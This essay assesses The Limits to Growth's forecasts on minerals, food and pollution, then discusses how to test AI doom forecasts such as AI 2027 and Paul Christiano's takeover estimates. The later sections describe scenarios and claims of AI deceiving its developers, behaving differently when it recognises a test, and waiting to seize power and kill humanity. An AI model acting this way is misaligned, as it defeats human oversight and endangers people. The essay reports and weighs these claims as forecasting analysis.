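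Nebel and colleagues used the growth of fossil fuel consumption as their proxy for resources, but the collapse in World3 depends on the stock that remains. Consumption can grow at the same rate whether the ground holds fuel for ten more years or for two hundred. Costa-Alves and colleagues tried known reserves, but these rose over the period because discoveries outpaced extraction, while the stock in World3 can only fall, so they left resources out of the fitting.

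Few worldwide records of the long-lived poisons that World3 counts as pollution go back far enough for a comparison. Carbon dioxide has an excellent record, but it does its harm by warming the planet, which the model's damage tables do not describe. Turner thought carbon dioxide could reach twice its natural level by 2050. On his scale that would be about ten times the 1970 level of pollution, at which soil in World3 loses a tenth of its fertility every year. That rate of loss was not based on climate research. The result also depends on which proxy is used. When Herrington used carbon dioxide and discarded plastic, the model's pollution was about 20 per cent too low by one measure and more than 60 per cent too high by the other.

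A better proxy would still not test the damage pollution does, because pollution has so far stayed well below the level at which it matters in the model. At its level in the year 2000, it reduces life expectancy in World3 by about 0.2 per cent, which is far too little to detect in mortality statistics. Costa-Alves and colleagues could not estimate its effect on death rates because widely different values fit the past data equally well.

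## Whether the report was a failed alarm

The report made several claims with different deadlines, and only some of them can be called failures so far. Meadows and colleagues expected minerals to become scarce and expensive, food per person to fall eventually, and pollution to rise with output. They also expected growth to end within a century, and thought that only deliberate limits on growth could prevent a collapse. The claim about minerals has held up poorly, the one about pollution has a mixed record, and it is too early to judge those about growth and collapse.

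### Reserves and prices

Meadows and colleagues thought the price rises had already begun. The price of mercury had risen by 500 per cent in 20 years, and that of lead by 300 per cent in 30. The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg used mercury as an example in *Environmental Alarmism, Then and Now* (2012), one of the fullest arguments that the report failed. Manufacturers replaced mercury in batteries, fillings and thermometers, consumption fell by 98 per cent, and by 2000 the price had dropped by 90 per cent.

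Known reserves of many minerals also grew while companies were mining them. Lomborg gives the figures for copper and gold below, and a Hoover Institution article gives those for iron ore.

| | Reserves at the start (tons) | Mined during the period (tons) | Reserves at the end (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 1970 to about 2010 | 280 million | 400 million | almost 700 million |
| Gold, 1970 to about 2010 | 10,980 | 81,410 | 51,000 |
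| Iron ore, 1950 to 2000 | 19 billion | 37.6 billion | 140 billion |

Lomborg concludes that the report's graphs showed resources moving in the wrong direction. But the falling curve represents everything usable in the ground, not known reserves, which grow with exploration and better techniques.

The figures are a better test of the table of reserves, which allowed for discoveries by multiplying known reserves by five. Copper mined since 1970 plus copper still in reserve comes to about four times the 1970 reserves, so the allowance was reasonable for copper. For gold the total is twelve times, so the allowance was far too small. Copper also lasted because demand grew more slowly than the table assumed. If demand had grown at the assumed 4.6 per cent a year, the world would have used about 900 million tons in those forty years, more than twice what it did use.

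The evidence on prices is similar. Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) found that chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten cost about as much in real terms as they did in 1900, although the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. She cites research that found no long-run trend in mineral prices since 1840. Lomborg thinks that commodity prices have generally fallen.

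This is strong evidence against a general scarcity so far, but weaker evidence against World3, because the standard run also implies fairly steady extraction costs until about 2010.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known test of scarcity was a bet between people who did not write the report. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), accepted together with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. They chose the five metals that Ritchie later studied and put $200 on each. Simon would pay them any rise in the inflation-adjusted price of this $1,000 basket by September 1990, and they would pay him any fall. All five metals became cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than 60 per cent, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

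Simon was somewhat lucky. If the bet had ended a year earlier, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than in 1980. When Ritchie repeated the bet for every decade since 1900, one metal at a time, each man would have won about half the time. Kiel and colleagues tested the whole basket of metals over every ten-year period ending between 1910 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of those bets, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent, according to HumanProgress's *Luck or insight*.

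Ehrlich could win most bets on prices that have no trend, partly because a price can fall by at most 100 per cent but can rise by any amount. If copper doubles and tin halves in one decade, and the reverse happens in the next, both prices end where they started, but in each decade Ehrlich wins $200 on one metal and loses only $100 on the other. His winning percentage therefore exaggerates how scarce the metals became, much as Simon's single victory exaggerates how abundant they became. Ritchie thinks ten years was too short to test either man's theory and sides with Simon because of the century-long record.

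Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second bet, with $1,000 on each of a list of trends. Econlib reprints the list, which begins with higher temperatures and more carbon dioxide in the air by the early 2000s. Simon declined, but he would have lost on both of these trends, which are closer than metal prices to the pollution dangers described in the report.

### Famine and the food supply

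Critics often quote Ehrlich's forecasts of famine alongside the report. In a 1967 article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), he predicted vast famines between 1970 and 1985. The next year, in *The Population Bomb*, he wrote that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". This forecast was dated and unconditional, and it was wrong. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) reports that famines killed 1.1 million people in the 2010s. Ehrlich died in March 2026. When a leading scientific journal published a tribute calling him a visionary, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that he had also supported coercive sterilisation in India.

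Meadows and colleagues made no such forecast. In the standard run, food per person rises into the twenty-first century before it falls. Lomborg reads the graph as a rise of more than 50 per cent between 1970 and 2010, followed by a drop of 70 per cent. Calories per person actually rose by a little over 25 per cent, and the share of people who were malnourished fell from 35 per cent to under 16. The model overestimated the rise, and the drop has not happened. But the gains were uneven. Turner noted in 2008 that grain production per person had peaked in the 1980s and was only a few per cent above its 1970 level, while meat production per person had grown by about 40 per cent.

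The warning of a "desperate land shortage" before 2000 assumed that each person would go on needing 0.4 hectares of farmland. By Lomborg's figures, the world was farming about 1.5 billion hectares in 2012, or 0.2 hectares per person. The report also allowed 0.08 hectares per person for houses, roads and other uses. At those rates, the report's 3.2 billion hectares of potential farmland would support about 11 billion people, slightly more than the peak that the United Nations expects in the 2080s.

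In *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (HumanProgress, 2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry credits the agronomist Norman Borlaug and the Green Revolution with at least doubling crop yields, and with raising them sixfold in Mexico. Meadows and colleagues included the new grain varieties in World3's equations but left them out of the simple land projection, which is the passage critics quote.

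### Pollution that fell and pollution that rose

In 1972, Meadows and colleagues wrote that virtually every pollutant measured over time seemed to be increasing exponentially. They acknowledged that technology might let industry expand while pollution fell, "but only at a high cost".

For several pollutants this was too pessimistic. Boudry points out that governments banned lead from petrol, factories removed soot and sulphur with filters and scrubbers, and countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the gases that damage the ozone layer. Frances Beinecke, an American environmentalist replying to Lomborg, noted that the US economy had grown by 207 per cent since the Clean Air Act of 1970. She cited an official estimate that each dollar spent on cutting pollution under the act had brought more than $40 in benefits. But Lomborg himself reported in 2012 that outdoor air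 pollution was still getting worse in the developing world and was killing perhaps 650,000 people a year there.

These successes are evidence against the report's pessimism about cost, but they don't show that markets reduce pollution without regulation. In most of these cases, governments limited a particular pollutant, and firms then found cheap ways to comply. Growth continued because the limits applied to emissions, not output.

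Carbon dioxide, by contrast, is building up faster than before. Its concentration in the air was growing by about 0.2 per cent a year when the report came out, and it grew by about 0.8 per cent in 2024. The authors had hoped that nuclear power would end the rise before it measurably affected the climate. Carbon dioxide is much harder to remove than lead or sulphur because it is the main product of burning the fuels that still supply most of the world's energy.

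Carbon dioxide fits the description of a dangerous pollutant in *The Limits to Growth* better than any other known pollutant, because it spreads worldwide, lasts a long time and does its harm slowly. The book said that nobody knew how much people could release before the climate changed irreversibly, but it gave carbon dioxide only a few paragraphs.

### Unfair dismissal and vindication

According to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, the report had a well-organised launch, with 250 guests at the Smithsonian and a publicity campaign paid for by the Xerox Corporation. Some early judgments were harsh. According to More, John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, called the book "sinister" and the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal called it "pretentious nonsense".

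Ugo Bardi, in an essay published on Resilience, denies that everyone laughed at the report from the start. Millions bought it, and the oil crisis of the 1970s seemed to confirm it. He thinks the same crisis later ruined its reputation. Many people had thought expensive oil was the predicted catastrophe, so when oil became cheap again in the 1980s, they concluded that the prediction had failed. Bailey's 1989 list of dates when resources would supposedly run out then seemed to prove them right.

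Specialists repeated the mistake. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins used similar figures in a published comment on Nordhaus's 1992 paper. Turner found that even the United Nations Environment Programme said in 2002 that the report had concluded the world would collapse by 2000.

Bardi also describes a broad coalition of opponents. Businesses feared for their growth, and economists feared losing influence. The Catholic Church disliked the emphasis on overpopulation, and the left suspected a trick to make workers give up hope of prosperity. Piccioni finds the same hostility in Italy from economists, the Church and the left. Bardi wonders whether industry organised the attacks, as chemical companies had organised against Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, but admits he has no evidence.

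The Club of Rome itself shifted its position in its second report, in 1974, which allowed some economic growth. Peccei called this part of an "evolving strategy". More makes the stronger claim that the Club disowned the first report in 1976 and admitted to misleading the public on purpose. The explanation he takes from *Time* is milder. It says the Club had wanted to jolt people out of the comfortable belief that growth could go on for ever.

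Bardi establishes that critics misrepresented the report, but this doesn't show that the report was right. To argue that it was, its defenders often cite Matthew Simmons, an energy investment banker who reviewed it in 2000. As quoted by the writer John Michael Greer (2022), Simmons found nothing in the book that had been "even vaguely invalidated". But in the standard run the economy is still growing in 2000, so a forecast of endless growth would have passed the same test. Greer adds that industrial output was already faltering and population peaking, as the model had predicted, but both were still growing.

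Lomborg is wrong to call it "sophistry" to point out that *The Limits to Growth* disclaimed exact predictions. He argues that readers understood the book as a set of clear predictions. That matters for judging how well its authors communicated, but it does not change what the book claimed about the world.

### What the report changed

The report quickly reached people in power. Sicco Mansholt, a Dutch socialist about to become president of the European Commission, read a draft and wrote to the sitting president in 1972. Boudry recounts that Mansholt proposed heavy taxes on inessential goods, a sharp cut in material goods per person, and financial penalties for families with too many children. At the end of his term, US president Jimmy Carter published *Global 2000*, an official study with a similar message. Neither Mansholt's letter nor *Global 2000* led to a policy of ending growth. Carter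 lost to Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against his environmental gloom. Turner observes that governments never adopted the main recommendations of *The Limits to Growth*.

Fear of overpopulation had serious consequences. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that *The Population Bomb* encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and also helped make contraception more widely available. Boudry blames Western doomsayers in general for the coercion. The report added to the same fear, but its share of the blame is hard to separate from Ehrlich's.

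Boudry is right, on the whole, to reject the argument some of the report's defenders would make, that the world avoided disaster because people listened. Population and output kept growing, so the world did not escape by following the report's advice. The improvements that did help mostly had other origins. Mexico's Green Revolution began in the 1940s, Carson's book appeared in 1962, and the United States passed the Clean Air Act and created its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. Research by chemists led to the treaty on the ozone layer. The report may have strengthened public support for such measures, but most of them would probably have come without it.

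Boudry also concedes, following the writer Jason Crawford, that pollution and food scarcity were real and urgent problems that would have got out of control if nobody had acted. He objects that the Club of Rome and Ehrlich discouraged technical solutions and recommended remedies worse than the problems. If the world had stopped growing in the 1970s, he argues, it would not have cheap solar panels or lithium-ion batteries today.

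The economists Jacobs and Likaj (2022) draw the opposite lesson, that the report is required reading today only because their profession dismissed it. Nobody can test what would have happened if economists had taken the report seriously. Lower carbon emissions since 1972 would certainly have meant less warming now, but a faster switch to clean energy could have achieved that without ending growth.

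### Which claims have failed and which remain open

| Claim | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most important minerals will be extremely costly by about 2072 | Not yet due, but no general rise in prices after more than fifty years |
| Without higher yields or slower population growth, land runs desperately short before 2000 | No shortage, because yields rose and population growth slowed |
| Food per person falls early in this century (standard run) | Failed so far |
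| Pollution rises with output | Failed for lead, sulphur and ozone-destroying gases in many countries; held for carbon dioxide |
| Growth ends by about 2072 | Undecided |
| Only deliberate limits on growth can prevent collapse | Undecided |

The United Nations expects population to peak only about a decade after the report's deadline for the end of growth. The main cause would be couples choosing to have fewer children. Industrial output shows no sign of a lasting peak.

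The claim about deliberate limits is the most important of the six and the hardest to judge. No government has tried to impose such limits on its whole economy, so the past fifty years and more have in effect been a test of whether technology and rules on particular pollutants are enough. So far they have been. But growth also lasts well into this century in the comprehensive-technology run, so continued growth in 2026 does not refute the claim. Refuting it would take several more decades of rising output, with falling carbon emissions and no general shortage of food or materials.

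## How to judge a conditional warning before its date

In World3's standard run, the world economy is still growing in 2000, so a prosperous 2000 was no evidence against a collapse some decades later. But anyone who warns of a disaster far enough ahead can defend the warning the same way. If nothing that happens before 2100 could count against a warning, people have no more reason to act on it than on any other story about 2100. Waiting until then to check it would defeat its purpose, which is to help people avoid the harm.

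Readers can check a conditional warning before its date by finding out whether its condition has held, whether the data so far fit it better than they fit rival forecasts, whether the mechanism it describes is already operating, and what the forecasters do when their dates pass.

### Whether people changed course

A predicted harm may never come because people heeded the warning. The ozone layer is a well-documented case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments phased the gases out under the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Paul Newman and colleagues, 2009)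 simulates a world in which CFC production grows by 3 per cent a year. In that simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065.

Nobody can observe the world without the Montreal Protocol, but good evidence supports the simulation of it. In 1987 research aircraft over Antarctica found that ozone was disappearing where chlorine compounds were abundant. After the treaty, chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked and began to fall, and ozone stopped declining. So the harm had begun before people acted, and their action was large enough to stop it.

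The year-2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and could have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many programmers concluded that the repairs had worked. John Quiggin, the economist who doubted Turner's timetable for collapse, pointed out that countries that had done little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. His comparison suggests that much of the money was wasted. It doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary, because some of the countries that did little were using software that others had already repaired.

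Anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't arrive can claim that the warning worked, but the claim is credible only if people changed their behavior enough to matter. They did not do so after The Limits to Growth was published. In 2030 someone could similarly credit a few mild safety rules with preventing an AI takeover. Forecasters can guard against this by stating in advance how large a slowdown would cancel their forecast.

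Climate scientists can allow for a change of course more exactly. A projection of warming combines a guess about future emissions with a model of how the planet responds to them. Suppose a model projected 0.9 degrees of warming from greenhouse gases that trap an extra 1.8 watts per square metre, and the world then warmed by only 0.6 degrees. The projection was 50 per cent too high. But if people emitted less than expected, and the gases trapped only 1.2 extra watts, then the projected and actual warming were both 0.5 degrees per watt, so the model of the planet was right and the error came from the guess about emissions.

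Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues made this correction in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). Of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, ten matched the observed warming without the correction and 14 matched it with the correction. James Hansen's 1988 projection was about 50 per cent too high, largely because he had expected more methane and CFCs than people released. The correction is fair because scientists measure the gases separately from the temperature, so they cannot choose values to make the model fit.

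AI forecasters could do something similar by comparing a system's abilities with the computing power its developers actually used, rather than with the date. They can't correct the estimated chance of an AI takeover this way, because there are no past takeovers to base an estimate on.

### Whether early data favour the warning

Data support a warning only if they are more likely when it is right than when it is wrong. Let $L$ be the ratio of those two likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the warning $W$ is right by $L$ to give the odds after seeing the data $D$:

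$$\frac{P(W\mid D)}{1-P(W\mid D)} = L \times \frac{P(W)}{1-P(W)}.$$

Suppose someone initially gives a warning a 30 per cent chance of being right, or odds of 0.43 (0.30/0.70). If the data are 1.2 times as likely under the warning as under its rivals, the odds rise to 0.51, a probability of about 34 per cent. If the data are ten times as likely, the probability rises to 81 per cent.

A model can therefore match the data closely and still become almost no more credible. The standard run tracked population and food for forty years, but so did runs with quite different endings, so $L$ was close to 1. More matches of this kind help only if they are independent. Five independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise a probability of 30 per cent to 52 per cent. But if five graphs all rise because the economy is growing, together they provide little more evidence than one.

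The absence of harm so far is also evidence. If a warning implied a 10 per cent chance of harm by now and rival views implied practically none, the absence of harm multiplies the odds that the warning is right, relative to its rivals, by about 0.9. World3's standard run showed no collapse by 2000, so the absence of collapse by that date left its odds unchanged.

### Whether the mechanism is at work and what happens to missed dates

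A trend can continue for many reasons, so it helps to look for the particular process that is supposed to cause the harm. Rising industrial output is compatible with almost any future, but if mining and drilling took a fast-growing share of the world's machinery, that would be much better evidence for the resource depletion in the standard run. Likewise, better test scores show that AI is becoming more capable, but a takeover also requires systems that work against the people in charge of them.

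Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new. They should not change them only after a failure and only to save the conclusion, as Warm did by enlarging World3's stock of resources when the collapse did not happen. A revision is more trustworthy if it follows a rule that the forecasters published in advance and that could also have brought the date closer.

Intermediate predictions make a conditional warning much easier to check before its date. The AI developer Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6 per cent. The article gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted what would happen along the way.

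### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, did make such predictions. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI takes over the company's programming in early 2027 and then improves itself, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every mental task. Researchers discover that it has been lying to them, and a committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company slows down and humanity survives. In the other it does not, and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

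In the ending of *AI 2027* where AI kills humanity, the killing happens in 2030, as co-author Eli Lifland confirmed in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Yet the magazine *Inc.* ran a headline saying an expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. The headline turned part of a conditional argument into a date for disaster, much as Ronald Bailey did with the mineral table in *The Limits to Growth*.

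For the authors, 2027 was the *mode*, the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive. Their *medians*, the dates by which they gave it a 50 per cent chance, were later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the mode, even if the forecaster thinks the event will probably come later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028, that others on the team had later ones, and that readers could treat the story as faster than about 80 per cent of the possibilities. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. That is an understandable reason to keep the date, but by putting 2027 in the title, the authors invited readers to mistake it for their median.

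The table shows their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Most of the figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half given in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

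| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

These dates have moved both earlier and later, unlike those of someone who keeps postponing a failed prophecy. But in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about three years away, and a year later it was still about three years away. If that continued, the forecast date would never arrive.

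Some reasons for the changes are better than others. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median later, partly because the group had corrected errors in its model. In April 2026 both men moved their dates earlier, partly because the length of programming task that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had estimated. Their model already used that measure, so this revision followed an existing rule. Kokotajlo also changed his standard after seeing the result. A new AI model had impressed him, so he cut the length of task he thought AI must manage before it could replace programmers, from three years of human work to one.

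AI Futures Project also grades its own predictions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The best score on a standard programming test was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The grade depends partly on the method, since averaging the individual predictions instead of their categories would have given a pace of 75 per cent.

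In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. It judged the section on mid-2026 less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI companies into a national project.

The group converts the pace into a new date by stretching the timetable. In the scenario, AI takes over programming about 21 months after publication. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, this takes 21/0.75, or 28 months, which gives August 2027. At 60 per cent it takes 35 months, which gives March 2028. The method is clear and anyone can repeat it, but it produces a new date however slow progress is. At 30 per cent it would give early 2031. The group checks whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it has not specified how slow or how different they would have to be before it abandoned the scenario.

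Since mid-2026 its forecasts have also been explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this and that some members had assumed it all along. The condition is reasonable, but critics need to know which delays would mean that it wasn't met and which would mean that the forecast was wrong.

Even if every prediction in *AI 2027* had come true so far, that would be evidence about how quickly AI is improving, but very little about whether people will lose control of it. The survival and extinction endings share the same story until late 2027, so revenue and test scores before then cannot favour one over the other. *AI 2027* states that its forecast to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends, and that the leap to superhuman AI could be up to five times slower or faster than it depicts. AI Futures Project's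 *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction.

### Christiano's three years

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That November, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and no person could stop them, any more than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at roughly 50% if development continued as fast as possible.

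His other figures have different conditions and periods. He gave the earliest in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) and two more in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The last column of the table shows how much it would count against each figure if the event did not happen in its period. The calculation assumes someone who initially gives Christiano's estimate a 30 per cent chance of being right and otherwise thinks the event practically impossible in that period.

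| Event | Condition | Period | Christiano's estimate | The 30 per cent after a quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (September) | None | 1 year | 4% | 29% |
| Loss of control (September) | None | 3 years | 15% | 27% |
| Takeover (November) | None | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% | 28% |
| Superintelligence (November) | No slowing | 1 year | About 33% | 22% |
| Takeover (November) | Fastest possible development | 3 years | About 50% | 18% |

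A year without a takeover would therefore be only weak evidence against Christiano's forecast, and should barely reassure anyone who had found it plausible. Three years of the fastest possible development would be a more serious test. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, applied the coin-flip odds to "the next year or so", although Christiano had given them for three years of unrestrained development. A critic who relied on that article could declare him wrong two years too early.

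His one-year estimate rose from 4 to about 10 per cent in two months. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems within about a month. He had written in September that his numbers were subjective and did not come from a model that gave stable estimates, but he had not named any result that would raise or lower them. The results are good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but much weaker evidence that it would turn against its developers.

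For that part, Christiano relies on the usual argument that training by reward can produce systems that seek power, and he thinks recent incidents have shown that the danger is not just theoretical. Such incidents are evidence about the mechanism, so they deserve more weight than another record test score.

He also said in Toronto that recent events were "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something very bad (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). That covers only half of the likelihood ratio, which also depends on how likely the same events would be in a world where AI misbehaves in tests, developers fix the faults, and no takeover follows.

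Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano's point that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. A dangerous system might then pass almost as often as a safe one, which would make a pass weak evidence of safety. Christiano is right about this, but it also means that passed tests can't show his warning to be wrong, so any evidence against it has to come from other observations.

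### What would count against each forecast, and by when

Kokotajlo's mid-2026 forecast offers one early check. He estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace them at about twenty times normal speed. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

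which points to the spring of 2028. On the way, programmers should be working at about five times normal speed by mid-2027. The measurement is the weak point, because the estimates he considered ran from 1.04 times in a study to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Both sides would have to agree on a method first.

| By | Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | The leading AI company's annualised revenue is far below $55 billion, and AI speeds up its software research by much less than 1.9 times | The pace of *AI 2027* |
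| Mid-2027 | AI still only doubles programmers' speed | Kokotajlo's forecast for 2028 |
| November 2027 | No superintelligence, although nobody slowed down | Christiano's one-in-three estimate, mildly |
| End of 2029 | AI still cannot replace programmers, although nobody slowed down | *AI 2027*, even at 60 per cent of its pace |
| November 2029 | No takeover after three years of the fastest possible development | Christiano's coin flip |
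| Six months after AI does all AI research | Training methods are improving no faster than before | The rapid self-improvement that both forecasts depend on |
| Three years after superintelligence | People still overrule such systems and shut them down in practice | The claim that present training methods lead to loss of control |

The last row needs a long wait because the AI in the extinction ending is in no hurry, as Lifland told AXRP. It cooperates until it has enough robots to survive without people, which takes more than two years. A quiet first year with superintelligence would therefore fit both the extinction ending and the happy one. Successful shutdowns would be better evidence than a quiet year, especially if the systems had something to lose and a real opportunity to resist.

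## The argument that doom prophecies always fail

Many sceptics do not wait for observations like these, because they think history has already given the answer. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have often predicted that civilisation was about to be ruined.
2. Every such prediction whose time has come was false.
3. *The Limits to Growth* was one of them.
4. Warnings of AI catastrophe are predictions of the same kind.
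5. So those warnings are probably false too.

The argument is an induction from past cases, so someone can make it without finding a mistake in anyone's reasoning about AI. Similarly, someone who has waited for twenty late buses can expect the next one to be late without knowing anything about its engine.

The Limits to Growth matters to the argument because experts wrote it. People who fear AI often reply that earlier scares came from people who did not understand the technology, and some did. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for fear that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists explained why it would not. The warnings about AI come from some of the field's most eminent researchers. But the 1972 warning also came from experts, so anyone who thinks that worried experts make the AI case different has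 to explain why the report is not a counterexample.

### Who makes the argument

The bluntest version of this argument is an Issues & Insights editorial, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had posted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The editors grouped his warning with Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve, President Carter's 1977 warning about oil, and a sentence about climate change that they attribute to the activist Greta Thunberg. They wrote that they would be concerned about AI if they had not heard "countless predictions" like this before.

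In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) lists both "existential risk" and "the limits of growth" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that he thinks has lasted six decades. He argues that such ideas are old, bad and in many cases derived from Communism, not that the report's predictions failed. He offers no evidence for this origin, and a shared origin would not make either idea false. He nonetheless concedes that the use of natural resources has "sharp limits, both real and political", and relies on technology to keep growth going. His list of "patron saints" includes William Nordhaus, who criticised the report without claiming to have refuted it.

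Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes a much more careful case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. After 1918 the fear was everywhere, and it has shifted from new weapons in general to nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI.

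In his account, popular apocalypses all develop in much the same way. Thinkers describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. This requires looser assumptions, which the careful ones acknowledge, as he says both the report and *AI 2027* do. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenario without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

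Landau-Taylor wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he does not conclude that the warnings about AI must be false. He complains that the prophets of AI doom leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". His life cycle explains how a fear can spread without being true. A true warning could spread in the same way, with the same films and lost caveats. The cycle therefore shows that popularity is poor evidence for a warning, but the cycle is not evidence against the warning itself.

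In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) objects to the authority that computers lend to such predictions. He traces "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations" from World3 to today's AI scenarios. Following Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, he adds that such forecasts turn questions about what people value into technical ones, on which only certain experts may speak. His history is shaky, because he presents World3 as rigorous backing for Ehrlich, but the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s do not occur in the model's standard run. Still, his main point, that a simulation adds no evidence beyond what went into it, holds for both World3 and the AI scenarios.

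Recht also calls AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on the plans of engineers and executives who have trillions of dollars to spend on carrying them out. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that doom prophecies always fail. Nobody in 1972 was trying to exhaust the world's copper. If an AI scenario describes what rich companies are trying to build, its account of what AI will be able to do is more likely to come true than an ordinary prophecy, and Recht himself says that the technologists' desires should scare us. But companies can plan to build powerful AI without planning to lose control of it. Recht asserts that they want a machine that rules or kills people, and he quotes none of them saying so.

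### How sceptics choose the list

The AI researcher Yann LeCun once compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. The blogger algon33 mentions the comparison in *The doomers were right* and notes that Scott Alexander, the co-author of *AI 2027*, had criticised this way of arguing. The argument is weak, because one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen. One could just as easily list dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and conclude that AI is worse than anyone thinks.

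People worried about AI like a similar story, in which an expert wrongly called something impossible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This story proves as little as the coffee example, since experts have also correctly called perpetual motion impossible.

A longer list is better evidence only if its author chose the cases without looking at how they turned out. Someone who searches for failed warnings will fill a page whether such warnings fail 99 per cent of the time or half the time. None of the writers above drew a fair sample or claimed to.

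Judging whether past warnings failed takes as much care as choosing which ones to count. algon33 argues that many of the warnings people now laugh at were partly right. Coffee houses did breed revolution, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did weaken the habit of memorising poems, though algon33 grants that the benefits outweighed the losses. These examples do not help either side much, because nobody was predicting the end of civilisation. The same goes for railways, which some Victorian doctors thought could drive passengers mad.

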